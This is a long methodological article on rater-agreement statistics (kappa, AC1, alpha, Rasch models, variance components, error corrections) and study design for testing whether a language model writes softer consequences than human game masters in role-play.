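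For a study of softening, Kraemer's reply seems closer to the truth. In the lopsided study, both raters found that the model was usually soft, but they never agreed that any particular outcome wasn't. Kappa measures only how well the raters can tell outcomes apart, so it should be low here. An AC1 of 0.76 would hide their failure to do so.

A low kappa and a high rate of "soft" could also come from two raters who weren't paying attention. Researchers can check by mixing in plainly harsh outcomes. If the raters call those soft too, their verdicts on the model's outcomes are very weak evidence.

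### A case where lopsided answers are only part of the explanation

Because the paradox is well known, people can also use it as an excuse. In *Stitching random text fragments into long-form narratives*, Pham, Russell and colleagues (2025) had models assemble stories, called Frankentexts, mostly by copying passages from human writers. Three hired annotators read 30 of these stories and answered yes-or-no questions about whether each was relevant to its prompt, whether it was coherent and whether a person or an AI had written it.

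The study reports "majority agreement", which appears to be the share of individual answers that match the majority answer for the same story. Readers can use this share to calculate how many stories got a unanimous answer and how often two annotators gave the same answer.

| Question | Share of the commoner answer | Majority agreement | Unanimous stories | Matching pairs | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
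| Relevance | 92% | 92% | 23 of 30 | 84% | 0.04 |
| Coherence | 71% | 83% | 15 of 30 | 67% | 0.19 |
| Human or AI author | 61% | 74% | 7 of 30 | 49% | −0.08 |

Pham and colleagues attribute the low kappas to lopsided answers. That is a good explanation for relevance, where nearly every answer was yes. It doesn't work for authorship, because the answers about who had written the stories were fairly balanced, and pairs of annotators agreed slightly less often than they would have by chance.

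The majority agreement of 74% makes this hard to see. With three annotators and two possible answers, at least two always match, so the measure can't fall below 67%, and annotators who answered by flipping coins would average 75%.

A researcher who gets a low kappa for "too soft" should therefore check how often raters chose that label before attributing the result to the paradox. The paradox is a plausible explanation if raters call 90% of outcomes too soft, but if they call 55% too soft, the low kappa probably reflects real disagreement.

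### What to report beside the coefficient

The full table of verdicts for each pair of raters is the most useful thing to publish, because readers can then compute any coefficient they prefer. Rao and Callison-Burch make a similar recommendation for model judges. They point out that swapping the two kinds of error leaves most agreement measures unchanged, so those measures can't distinguish a strict judge from a lenient one.

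The same is true of raters with different thresholds. If all 30 disagreements in the original table of 100 outcomes went in one direction, with the first rater always wanting something harsher, the rows would become (30, 20, 0), (0, 30, 10) and (0, 0, 10). Percent agreement would stay at 70% and ordinal alpha at 0.68, while plain kappa would rise slightly, from 0.51 to 0.52. But the first rater would call 50% of the outcomes too soft and the second 30%, whereas both called 40% too soft in the original table. A study should therefore report each rater's rate of "too soft".

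A report of agreement should also explain how it handled "cannot tell" answers. In an example from Rao and Callison-Burch, a person and a model judge the same 100 cases, and each answers "cannot assess" 20 times. Counting "cannot assess" as a third answer gives 60% agreement and a kappa of 0.37. Dropping every case where either rater chose it leaves 70 cases, with 71% agreement and a kappa of 0.42.

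Mixing the two approaches can mislead readers more seriously. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 model judges with people on MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges choose the better of two answers. They warn that a judge with 85% agreement has a kappa of only about 0.48, but it would be 0.70 if people chose the two answers equally often. The percentage left out comparisons that people had called a tie, and the kappa probably included them, which would explain much of the gap.

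Every coefficient also needs an interval. Rao and Callison-Burch give a formula for the balanced study above. With 100 outcomes, that study's kappa of 0.60 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.44 to 0.76. For other coefficients, the usual method is a *bootstrap*. The researcher draws a new sample from the outcomes at random, allowing repeats, recomputes the coefficient, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the recomputed values form the interval. For the original 100 outcomes, the interval for ordinal alpha would run from about 0.58 to 0.78.

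If each scenario produced several outcomes, the researcher should draw whole scenarios. Outcomes from the same scenario tend to be similar, so drawing them separately makes the interval too narrow. The choice of software also affects the interval's accuracy. In simulations, Hughes found that one common procedure for alpha produced "95%" intervals that contained the true value only 74% of the time.

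In a small study, a single item can change alpha substantially. In an example with four raters and twelve items, Hughes gets an alpha of 0.74, with an interval from 0.46 to 1. Leaving out one item that every rater answered differently raises alpha to 0.86.

Agreement should also be broken down by genre, because pooling can create agreement that doesn't exist within any genre. Suppose the balanced study contained 50 horror outcomes and 50 light-adventure outcomes:

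| | Horror | Light adventure | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say "soft" | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Only one rater says "soft" | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Both say "not soft" | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Kappa | −0.11 | −0.11 | 0.60 |

In each genre, the raters split the ten disagreements evenly. They agree that the model is softer in horror than in adventure, and this agreement accounts for the whole 0.60. Within each genre, they don't agree on which outcomes are the exceptions.

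Finally, a study should report how well raters agree with themselves on repeated outcomes, using the same coefficient. If Ana's kappa with herself is 0.65 and her kappa with Ben is 0.60, most of their disagreement may just be inconsistency. If her kappa with herself is 0.95, she and Ben have a stable difference of opinion. But high self-agreement doesn't show that a rater is right. Two of the model judges tested by Norman and colleagues gave almost the same verdicts every time, with a reliability above 0.95, while strongly favouring answers in a particular position.

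*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) is a good example of fuller reporting. It gives an alpha of 0.571 for one annotator's grades and a reliability of 0.802 for the panel's average, both with intervals. It also shows that alpha stays between 0.554 and 0.581 whichever annotator is left out, so the result does not depend on any one annotator.

### Customary cut-offs

The best-known labels for kappa come from Landis and Koch. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* lists them as "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that, and calls these categories arbitrary. By these labels, plain kappa for the original 100 outcomes would be moderate, ordinal alpha substantial, and the intraclass correlation for the average of two raters almost perfect.

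Applying the labels to AC1 causes similar problems. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing a personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, so the same ratings counted as "moderate" agreement by kappa and "substantial" agreement by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using the labels for AC1 at all.

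Other conventions are stricter. Social scientists often rely on data only when alpha is at least 0.80, draw tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard data below that. For model judges, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a kappa above 0.6 and more than 80% agreement with people.

*Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses a relative standard instead. It counts a model judge as human-like if the judge's average kappa with people is within one standard deviation of the average among people. This is more sensible for subjective tasks, because it doesn't require more agreement than people can reach. But a poor judge could pass if people barely agree with each other.

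These conventions can help a researcher decide whether to trust individual verdicts, for example before using them to train a model, but they can't settle whether a model softens consequences. Suppose a journal accepted such claims only from studies with a kappa of at least 0.60. It would accept the balanced study, where raters called half of the outcomes soft, and reject the lopsided one, where they called 90% soft. This rule would make evidence of softening harder to publish when a model was more uniformly soft.

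## Testing for softening when raters disagree

Suppose three large panels each judge 100 of a model's outcomes. On every panel, 60% of all verdicts are "too soft" and 40% are "correct".

| Panel | How the verdicts fall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip | Every outcome splits the panel 60 to 40, and chance decides which raters are on which side | 0 |
| Unanimous | Every rater calls the same 60 outcomes too soft and the same 40 correct | 1 |
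| Divided | 60% of the raters call all 100 outcomes too soft, and the other 40% call none of them too soft | 0 |

"Raters found 60% of the outcomes too soft" is a fair summary of the unanimous panel's ratings, because those raters share a standard and the researcher can list the 60 outcomes that fail to meet it. The standard could still be odd, especially if it came from strict guidelines.

On the divided panel, the 60% figure combines one group of raters who always find the model too soft with another who never do. Hiring more raters from the same population would show more precisely how common each view is, but it wouldn't show which view to use.

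The coin-flip panel provides the least support for a claim of softening, because its verdicts don't identify any outcome as softer than another. The raters may all be wavering because every outcome sits right on their thresholds, or they may have clicked without reading.

Taking a majority vote on each outcome makes things worse. The unanimous panel still reports 60 soft outcomes, but the coin-flip and divided panels now report 100. If the divided panel had contained 40% strict raters instead of 60%, it would have reported none.

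### Telling guesswork from a lasting split

If a study records only how many raters chose each answer, the coin-flip and divided panels look identical. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that no analysis of anonymous either-or answers can separate such cases, because those answers show only the overall balance of opinion. They add another possibility that would look the same. If 80% of raters had no view and guessed, while the other 20% said "too soft", the total saying "too soft" would again be 60%.

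The easiest remedy is to record which rater gave each verdict. Each rater on the coin-flip panel answers "too soft" close to 60% of the time, while each rater on the divided panel answers it either always or never.

Individual rates can still miss a lasting disagreement. Ana and Ben might each call 60 outcomes too soft but choose different ones, and give the same answers when asked again. Having raters judge the same outcomes twice reveals this disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues show that the useful quantity is how often two raters disagree with each other, minus how often a rater disagrees with their own earlier answer. On both the coin-flip and divided panels, two raters disagree about 48% of outcomes. Raters on the coin-flip panel also contradict their own earlier answers 48% of the time, so the difference is zero. Raters on the divided panel never contradict themselves, so the difference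 is 48 points.

That result depends on raters having forgotten their first answers. Repeat ratings also don't show how many raters had no view, which is another reason to offer "cannot tell" as an answer.

Real studies contain both lasting splits and differences in threshold. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators rate how similar two model responses were. Alpha was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning, yet individual annotators were very consistent when they saw the same pairs again much later in reversed order. These annotators were more like the divided panel than the coin-flip one.

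Thresholds differed more visibly in *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026). In one round, a new annotator labelled 66.7% of items as stigmatising, while the two returning annotators labelled 30.0% and 24.7%. Including the new annotator raised the average rate from about 27% to about 40%.

A rater can give stable answers without thinking, for example by pressing "correct" every time without reading. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) therefore recommends also checking whether raters' answers are consistent across related items. Suppose a rater calls a broken leg too soft for a leap from a train, but calls bruises correct for a similar leap from a speeding lorry in the same story. That rater probably has no settled standard, even if they give the same answers a month later. Adding a few plainly soft outcomes, like the fall from an aeroplane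 that ends in a sore ankle, would test the 40% of the divided panel who never say "too soft".

Some researchers think low agreement about personal thresholds needs no remedy. In *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026), people used a slider to report their own threshold for a judgement, and alpha was 0.06. The paper argues that low agreement is expected when people describe a personal standard, and that researchers should ask whether the average is stable. This is reasonable if they want to know the average. But the divided panel's average would be extremely stable even though it described none of the raters.

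### What random mistakes do to the rate

Even raters who share a standard will sometimes misread an outcome or press the wrong button. Suppose they recognise 80% of the outcomes that really are too soft, which is their *sensitivity*, and correctly clear 80% of the others, which is their *specificity*. The rate they report will be:

> reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

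*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this formula to model judges, but it works equally well for human raters. The formula gives the following results for three models.

| True rate of "too soft" | Correctly caught | False alarms | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48% | 8% | 56% |
| 30% | 24% | 14% | 38% |
| 10% | 8% | 18% | 26% |

The true rates of the top two models differ by 30 points, but their reported rates differ by only 18. With these error rates, the reported gap between any two models is 60% of the true gap (sensitivity + specificity − 1), so random mistakes can hide a real difference.

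Rater errors also inflate the measured rate of rare faults. The last model is too soft only 10% of the time, but raters report 26%, and more than two-thirds of those verdicts are false alarms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports the same pattern in content moderation, where the false alarm rate matters most for rare violations. For the last model, raising sensitivity to 90% would change the reported rate only from 26% to 27%, while raising specificity to 90% would lower it to 17%. A finding that even the best model softens a quarter of its outcomes might therefore mostly reflect false alarms.

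A researcher who knows the error rates can work backwards. The method is called the Rogan–Gladen correction, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives it as:

> true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the last model, this correction turns 26% back into 10%. But the result is very sensitive to the estimated error rates. If the researcher had estimated specificity at 75%, the corrected rate would be about 2%, and at 85% it would be about 17%.

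The error rates may also differ between the sources being compared. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, measured its classifier's mistakes on material built around AI reviews and then applied the same error rates to pairs of human reviews. The paper describes the assumption that the rates carry over as plausible but untested.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where such an assumption fails. A model judge marked two models' answers to biology questions. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for one model's answers and only 1.09 for the other's. A sum of 1 would mean the judge couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. Fiedler also found that using the judge's error rates on one model's answers to correct both models' scores could produce a confident result in the wrong direction.

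The same thing could happen in role-play without any correction. Suppose that 40% of a model's outcomes and 30% of human game masters' outcomes are too soft. Raters have 80% sensitivity and specificity for the game masters' plain prose. The model's vivid prose makes them more forgiving, so their sensitivity falls to 50% and their specificity rises to 90%. They will report that 38% of the game masters' outcomes are too soft, and 26% of the model's.

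### What "true" means here

Whether an outcome in a horror story is too soft depends on the standard used to judge it, whereas a biology question has a right answer. The standard could be the player's own verdict, the majority verdict of a particular kind of rater, or published guidelines. It could also be each rater's settled view, meaning the verdict they would give most often if they could judge the outcome afresh many times.

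The choice determines what counts as a mistake. If the majority sets the standard, Dev is mistaken whenever most of the panel wants something harsher. On the divided panel, all 100 outcomes would then count as too soft, and fully correcting the minority's "mistakes" would raise the rate from 60% to 100%.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes disagreement that comes from inattention or unclear instructions ("noise") from disagreement that comes from raters' beliefs and experience ("signal"). The arithmetic above can correct for noise. For a study of softening, the safest standard is usually each rater's settled view, because the correction then removes lapses and leaves Carla and Dev's real disagreement in the results. Showing raters some outcomes more than once can indicate roughly how common those lapses are.

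### Comparing the model with human game masters

A rate of 60% means little without a comparison, which *reference outcomes* provide. Human game masters write these outcomes for the same scenarios, and raters judge them alongside the model's without knowing which are which. Strict raters will be strict about both, so comparing each rater's two rates removes much of the effect of their threshold.

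For example, suppose a model's outcomes for ten scenarios have severities of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. In each scenario, the game master's outcome is one point more severe.

| Rater's threshold | Model's outcomes called too soft | Game masters' outcomes called too soft |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 4 | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 6 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 9 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

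These raters would report softening rates anywhere from 30% to 100% for the model, but none of them would find the game masters softer. The comparison is imperfect because the gap shrinks for raters with extreme thresholds. The strictest rater sees no difference, and neither would anyone on the divided panel if they treated the game masters' outcomes the same way as the model's. If a study has many such raters, it can ask them to rate severity from 0 to 10 or to say which of two outcomes is milder.

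Raters can also disagree about which source is softer without anyone being biased. For example, a model's outcomes might all have a severity of 5, while half of the game masters' outcomes have a severity of 2 and half have a severity of 8. A rater who considers anything below 4 too soft will say that of none of the model's outcomes and half of the game masters', while a rater with a threshold of 6 will say it of all of the model's outcomes and half of the game masters'. Both raters are right, because the two sources have the same average severity but the model's outcomes vary less. A study should therefore report the full distribution of severities from each source.

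Reference outcomes don't correct for raters who react differently to the two sources. Some raters will recognise a model's style even when it isn't labelled, and they may mark it down out of distrust or mark it up because it reads smoothly. An editor who doesn't know the study's purpose can rewrite both sets in a similar style and length, as long as someone then checks that the injuries are unchanged. Researchers can also ask raters to guess the sources, but only after they have given all their verdicts.

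Even a perfect comparison shows only that the model is softer than these game masters, not that it is softer than the genre requires. Game masters may go easy on players because killing a friend's character is awkward, so a model that matches them could still be too soft for grim horror. Or they may enjoy cruelty, in which case the softer model may be closer to what players asked for. If raters often call the reference outcomes "too harsh", being softer than the game masters may be an improvement.

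*Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also measures models against a human reference. Changing the language of the prompt changed the size of the bias but never its direction. The bias was largest when models answered as themselves, smaller when they played a persona, and smallest when they predicted someone else's choice. A model might similarly give milder outcomes when told to be a game master than when asked what a game master would write. A study that uses only one prompt can't measure how much of the gap between models and the human reference comes from the prompt.

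### Estimating thresholds with the many-facet Rasch model

Comparing rates within raters is harder when different raters see different outcomes. The *many-facet Rasch model*, a statistical model from educational testing, handles this by estimating everyone's threshold at once. Thomas Eckes explains it in the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009), where the aim is to grade students fairly when some examiners are stricter than others. Adapted to outcomes, with the answers in the order "too soft", "correct", "too harsh", it looks like this:

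> log (probability of an answer ÷ probability of the answer just before it) = source − scenario − rater − step

- **Source** is how harsh the outcomes from the model, or from the game masters, tend to be.
- **Scenario** is how harsh an outcome the genre and the player's preference call for, so it is higher for grim horror than for light adventure.
- **Rater** is the rater's threshold. Carla's is high and Dev's is low.
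- **Step** is where an answer starts to give way to the next one. There is one step from "too soft" to "correct" and another from "correct" to "too harsh".

The terms are in *logits*, or units of log-odds. Adding one logit to the right-hand side multiplies the odds of the harsher answer by about 2.7.

Suppose the game masters are one logit harsher than the model (0.5 versus −0.5), the scenario term is 0.5, and the steps are at −1 and 1. The formula then predicts these rates of "too soft".

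| Rater | Threshold | Model | Game masters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | −1.5 | 12% | 3% |
| Ana | 0 | 47% | 21% |
| Carla | 1.5 | 81% | 60% |

The gap is 9 points for Dev, 26 for Ana and 21 for Carla, but the same one-logit difference between the sources explains all three. In a real study, the researcher starts with the verdicts, uses software to find the values that best fit them, and reads off the difference between the sources. Raters don't all have to judge the same outcomes, but the sets they judge have to overlap enough to link the raters.

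Collecting more verdicts wouldn't be enough on its own. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, point out that if judges lean in one direction, more data only narrows the interval around the wrong answer. When they reanalysed an existing comparison of chat models and allowed for several such biases, the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.80, so roughly one pair of models in ten changed order.

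Training doesn't reliably remove differences in raters' thresholds. Eckes analysed 18 examiners who marked German essays on a four-level scale after extensive training. The strictest examiner's adjusted average was still 1.23 levels below the most lenient one's. Another pair agreed on only 5 of the 21 essays they shared, with a weighted kappa of 0.22, but the same examiner gave the lower mark in all 16 disagreements. *Measuring the Impact of Judge Severity* concludes that correcting for judges' severity is more practical and fairer than trying to remove it through training.

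Raters can also agree closely because they are both strict. The two strictest examiners in Eckes's data had a weighted kappa of 0.67, as high as that of any pair he examined. In a softening study, two raters as strict as Carla would also agree well, and they would judge nearly every model too soft.

The Rasch model can correct for whether Carla or Dev happened to rate an outcome, but it can't determine the right threshold. It usually sets the average rater's threshold to zero, and that average depends on who joined the panel. It is therefore much better at estimating the difference in severity between a language model and game masters than at showing that either is too soft.

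### Where two camps break the model

According to Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, the Rasch model treats each rater as an independent expert with their own leniency and assumes that the separate effects add up. For role-play, it therefore assumes that Carla is stricter than Dev by the same amount in every scenario and for both sources, and that raters differ along a single scale from milder to harsher.

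A rater's strictness often varies. Eckes tested whether each of the examiners was equally strict on three marking criteria, and 10 of the 54 combinations of examiner and criterion departed noticeably from what the model predicted.

Two camps of raters could differ as Ben and Carla might, with one wanting harsher outcomes than the other in war stories but milder ones in ghost stories. Because neither camp is consistently stricter, the model may give both similar thresholds and treat their disagreement as random error.

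The *residuals*, the differences between the actual verdicts and the predicted ones, can reveal this. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted Rasch models to ratings of 1,600 news summaries, one for human raters and one for model judges. They averaged the size of the residuals for each summary on each quality, such as coherence. People and models agreed moderately about which summaries were good, with a correlation of 0.37, but much less about where large residuals remained, with a correlation of 0.15. In role-play, a researcher could list the outcomes with the largest residuals and check whether the same raters keep taking the same side. If most of these outcomes are from ghost stories, the researcher can add a term for how each rater treats each genre, or analyse the opposing groups of raters separately.

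The model fails more obviously with the divided panel. Raters who always or never say "too soft" have thresholds beyond the outcomes in the study, so those thresholds have no finite best estimate. These raters also provide no information about the difference between the sources.

The basic version also assumes that the steps are spaced the same way for every rater. Ana's and Ben's spacing differs, because only Ana accepts death. A more flexible version gives each rater their own steps, but the usual rule of thumb is that it needs at least ten of each answer from each rater.

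Another useful check is whether the steps between answers are in the right order. If they aren't, "correct" is never the most likely answer at any severity, and the scale isn't working as intended. Raters can agree well even when this happens. In *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), nine language models rated social media comments for signs of hate speech. On a question about violence, the models' alpha was 0.76, although the steps between its answers were out of order.

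Finally, the researcher can add a term for how each rater treats each source. Eckes did the equivalent for male and female students and found no examiner who treated them differently from what the statistical model predicted. But this test only compares raters with each other, so if every rater is equally suspicious of machine-written prose, their suspicion will look like a real difference in harshness. Eckes had earlier research on how men's and women's writing scores usually differ, which helped to rule out a bias shared by all the examiners. Nobody has comparable evidence for language models and game masters, so the researcher has to rely on blinding and careful editing to guard against a shared bias.

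### Counting which way each rater leans

A simpler check, which doesn't require a statistical model, is to subtract each rater's rate of "too soft" for the reference outcomes from their rate for the model's outcomes, then count how many raters have a positive result. This is a two-sided *sign test*. If raters were equally likely to lean either way, the chance of at least 18 out of 20 leaning the same way, in either direction, would be about 0.0004. For at least 15 out of 20, it would be about 0.04.

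Raters can pass this test even if they have completely different thresholds and their kappa on individual outcomes is close to zero. Raters who show no difference don't count towards either side, but the study should report how many there were. A result of 18 to 2 is less impressive if another 60 raters saw no difference.

The test has an important weakness when all raters judge the same outcomes. If a study has only five scenarios, and the model happens to be gentle in four of them, nearly every rater will lean the same way. Their agreement is then good evidence about those outcomes, but not much evidence about how the model behaves in general. The researcher should also count by scenario, because a general tendency should appear in most scenarios as well as for most raters.

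*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) provides an example of readers who agree more about the direction of a difference than about its size. Three students of Korean language and literature scored 30 argumentative essays on a 100-point scale. School students had written six of the essays, and four language models had written the other 24. On average, the models' essays scored 18.35 points higher.

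| Reader | Average for school students | Average for models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 50.7 | 75.6 | 25.0 |
| A2 | 55.3 | 70.1 | 14.8 |
| A3 | 54.3 | 69.6 | 15.3 |

Every reader gave every model a higher average than they gave the school students, so no single strict or lenient reader created the difference. The size of the difference is much less certain, since A1's gap is about 10 points larger than the others'. Three readers are also too few for the sign test to show much, because all three would lean the same way a quarter of the time even if each were equally likely to lean either way.

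The readers didn't agree on which group did better on some individual qualities. For natural Korean phrasing, A1 scored every model above the school students, A2 scored every model below them, and A3 tied the students with one model and put them ahead of the other three. The school students' average was higher overall, but the readers didn't agree that they wrote more naturally. A role-play study could have the same problem if it combined injuries, lost allies and failed missions into one overall "consequences" score.

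The readers agreed about the total partly because the scoring rewarded spelling and a suitable register (level of formality), which accounted for 44.7% of the gap. The gap also depended on the human writers. It was 24.75 points for elementary-school essays and 8.63 for high-school ones, although each group contained only two student essays. A model could likewise look much softer when compared with veteran horror game masters than with beginners.

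The readers were also less blind to who wrote the essays than a softening study would need. They had helped to write the scoring rules after learning who wrote an earlier set of essays, and they guessed the source of each new essay while scoring it. A shared reaction to essays that seemed machine-written could have shifted all three readers' scores in the same direction. The rater-by-rater count protects against a few unusual raters, but it can't detect a bias that all the raters share.

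### What each claim needs

These claims are in order of how much evidence they need.

1. **"This outcome was too soft."** The study needs a panel of a stated kind, and most of its members have to give that verdict. It should report the exact share. Kappa is unnecessary for a single outcome, and the verdict says almost nothing about what the model usually does.

2. **"These raters find most of this model's outcomes too soft."** This needs many scenarios, each rater's own rate, and some repeated and obvious outcomes to rule out guessing. If the panel is divided, the honest version is "60% of these raters find the model too soft, and 40% don't."

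3. **"This model is softer than these game masters."** Raters have to judge both sources blind, on the same scenarios and in similar prose. The difference should run in the same direction for most raters and in most scenarios. This claim can survive a very low kappa, because it doesn't depend on raters agreeing about individual outcomes. The same evidence would support a claim that one model is softer than another.

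4. **"This model is too soft for grim horror when the player accepts death."** A comparison with game masters is no longer enough. The researcher has to choose a standard in advance and explain why it is a good one, whether it comes from players, experienced game masters or published guidelines. "Too soft" has to be clearly more common than "too harsh", since a model that makes both mistakes equally often is erratic rather than soft. The result should also hold for a second panel or a second team's guidelines. If only strict raters reach it, the claim has to mention them.

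5. **"This model softens consequences."** The evidence for the previous claim has to hold in several genres, for several player preferences and with differently worded prompts. Some of the players should want their characters to be safe, because a mild outcome is then correct and raters who call it too soft are ignoring the request. Some raters should also see later turns, in case the model makes up for a gentle fall by having the suspect's friends waiting at the bottom of the embankment.

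## How many scenarios and how many raters

A study needs many verdicts on a single outcome to support a claim about that outcome, but many scenarios and many different raters to support a claim about a model. It can therefore be large enough for one kind of claim and far too small for the other.

### A dependable verdict on one outcome

Ana's verdict on the broken leg is a poor guide to what other horror players would think of it. Averaging several raters' verdicts gives a better one. The formula used earlier to average intraclass correlations, known as the *Spearman–Brown formula*, predicts how much better:

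> reliability of the average = *k* × r ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × r)

Here *r* is one rater's reliability and *k* is the number of raters. If *r* is 0.30, which would be unsurprising for appropriateness verdicts, the formula gives these results.

| Raters | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 21 | 0.90 |

A reliability of 0.81 means that if a second panel of ten raters from the same population judged the same outcomes, the two panels' averages would correlate at about 0.81. With panels of three, the correlation would be only 0.56, so a list of the model's softest outcomes would change a good deal from one panel to the next.

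Textbooks usually derive the Spearman–Brown formula for interchangeable measurements, which raters are not. Ellis and Sijtsma (2024), in *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula*, proved that it holds for long tests even when their questions differ, as long as the questions are a random sample and their errors are uncorrelated. If we treat raters like test questions, they don't have to think alike, but they should be a random sample of the relevant players and judge independently. Ellis and Sijtsma also found that the formula can predict too much reliability when a short test measures several things at once. A pilot with three raters who want different kinds of horror could have the same problem.

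*Coding and Validation for Breadth and Desirability of 1,214 English Adjectives* reports reliabilities of 0.99 and 0.93 for its averaged ratings, but averaging 100 raters would give 0.93 even if a single rater's reliability were only 0.12. A study should therefore also report the number of raters and the reliability of a single rater.

### A dependable average for a model

The Spearman–Brown formula covers only one dimension, here the number of raters. *Reliability of Health Information on the Internet* recommends *generalizability theory* for studies that could add either raters or items. The theory divides the variation in scores by source, and the amount from each source is called a *variance component*.

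Suppose a researcher codes "too soft" as −1, "correct" as 0 and "too harsh" as +1. A model's average is then its share of "too harsh" verdicts minus its share of "too soft" ones. If every rater judges one outcome from every scenario:

> variance of the average = scenario variance ÷ S + rater variance ÷ R + remaining variance ÷ (S × R)

S is the number of scenarios and R is the number of raters. Scenario variance is how much the outcomes really differ in perceived softness, and rater variance is how much raters differ in overall strictness. The remaining variance includes lapses and disagreements about particular outcomes.

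Nobody has published these variance components for role-play, so the values here are illustrative: 0.15 for scenarios, 0.10 for raters and 0.35 for the rest. They match the single-rater reliability of 0.30 used above, because 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.35) = 0.30. That calculation leaves out rater variance because a rater who is equally strict about every outcome still ranks them in the same order. When judging how soft outcomes are, strictness counts as error, so reliability falls to 0.25. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) makes the same distinction between relative and absolute error.

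The *standard error* is the square root of the variance of the average, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the average. Here are four ways to allocate 600 verdicts.

| Scenarios | Raters | Variance from scenarios | Variance from raters | Remaining variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 | 0.0008 | 0.0333 | 0.0006 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 12 | 0.0030 | 0.0083 | 0.0006 | 0.11 |
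| 30 | 20 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0006 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 30 | 0.0075 | 0.0033 | 0.0006 | 0.11 |

If the model's average is −0.30, the interval with 50 scenarios and 12 raters runs from about −0.51 to −0.09, so the model tends to soften consequences. With 200 scenarios and three raters, the interval runs from −0.66 to 0.06, so the model might not tend in either direction.

With three raters, the standard error can't fall below 0.18 however many scenarios they judge, because the rater variance is still divided by three. Three raters therefore can't support a claim about players in general. The researcher also has only those three raters from which to estimate how much players vary, so the 95% interval should extend about four standard errors either way instead of two.

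This problem is easy to miss. Treating the 600 verdicts as independent would give a standard error of 0.03. Treating Ana, Ben and Carla as the only raters of interest gives 0.04, which is valid for a narrower claim about how those three would judge more of the model's outcomes.

Too few scenarios cause the same problem. With 20 scenarios, no number of raters can bring the standard error below 0.09. Twenty scenarios spread over four genres also leave only five per genre, so 50 scenarios with 12 raters would usually be better than 20 scenarios with 30 raters, even though the standard errors are equal.

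Raters don't all have to judge every scenario, either. If 60 raters each judged ten of the 200 scenarios, with three raters per scenario as before, the study would still need only 600 verdicts, but its standard error would fall to 0.05 because the verdicts would come from many more people. Ten verdicts reveal little about any one rater, though, so this design is bad at showing whether the panel has split into camps. Sixty experienced horror game masters may also be hard to find.

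### Comparing two sources

Differences in raters' strictness mostly cancel out when the same people judge both the model's outcomes and the reference outcomes. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) shows that the standard error still grows when people differ in how they react to the two conditions, here the model's and the reference outcomes.

The formula keeps its shape, but now applies to the gap between the two sources:

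> variance of the average gap = variance of the gap across scenarios ÷ S + variance of the gap across raters ÷ R + remaining variance ÷ (S × R)

Suppose the gap has a variance of 0.20 across scenarios. The remaining variance is 0.70, twice the earlier figure, because each gap involves two verdicts. Assume the variance across raters is 0.02 if they mostly see the same gap and 0.10 if they react to the sources very differently. Each design below again uses 600 verdicts, half for each source.

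| Scenarios | Raters | Standard error if raters see similar gaps | Standard error if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 25 | 12 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

If separate panels of three judged the two sources on 100 scenarios, the standard error would be about 0.27. Using the same three raters for both sources reduces it to 0.10, but only if the raters see similar gaps between the sources. A researcher can't assume they do, and three raters are too few to check.

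In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) audited their own study and found that its raters disagreed. Three fluent Bangla speakers had rated how well emojis chosen by eight language models captured the emotion of 290 sentences. Each speaker rated every model's choice for every sentence, giving 6,960 ratings in total. The raters' averages were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31 out of 5. These differences would have been harmless if the raters had favoured the same models, but they favoured different ones.

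The raters favoured different models. The usual test, which ignores the choice of raters, found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of models, but a test that accounted for that choice found none. Claude 3 Haiku came third with the full panel, but removing one rater put it first and removing another put it last.

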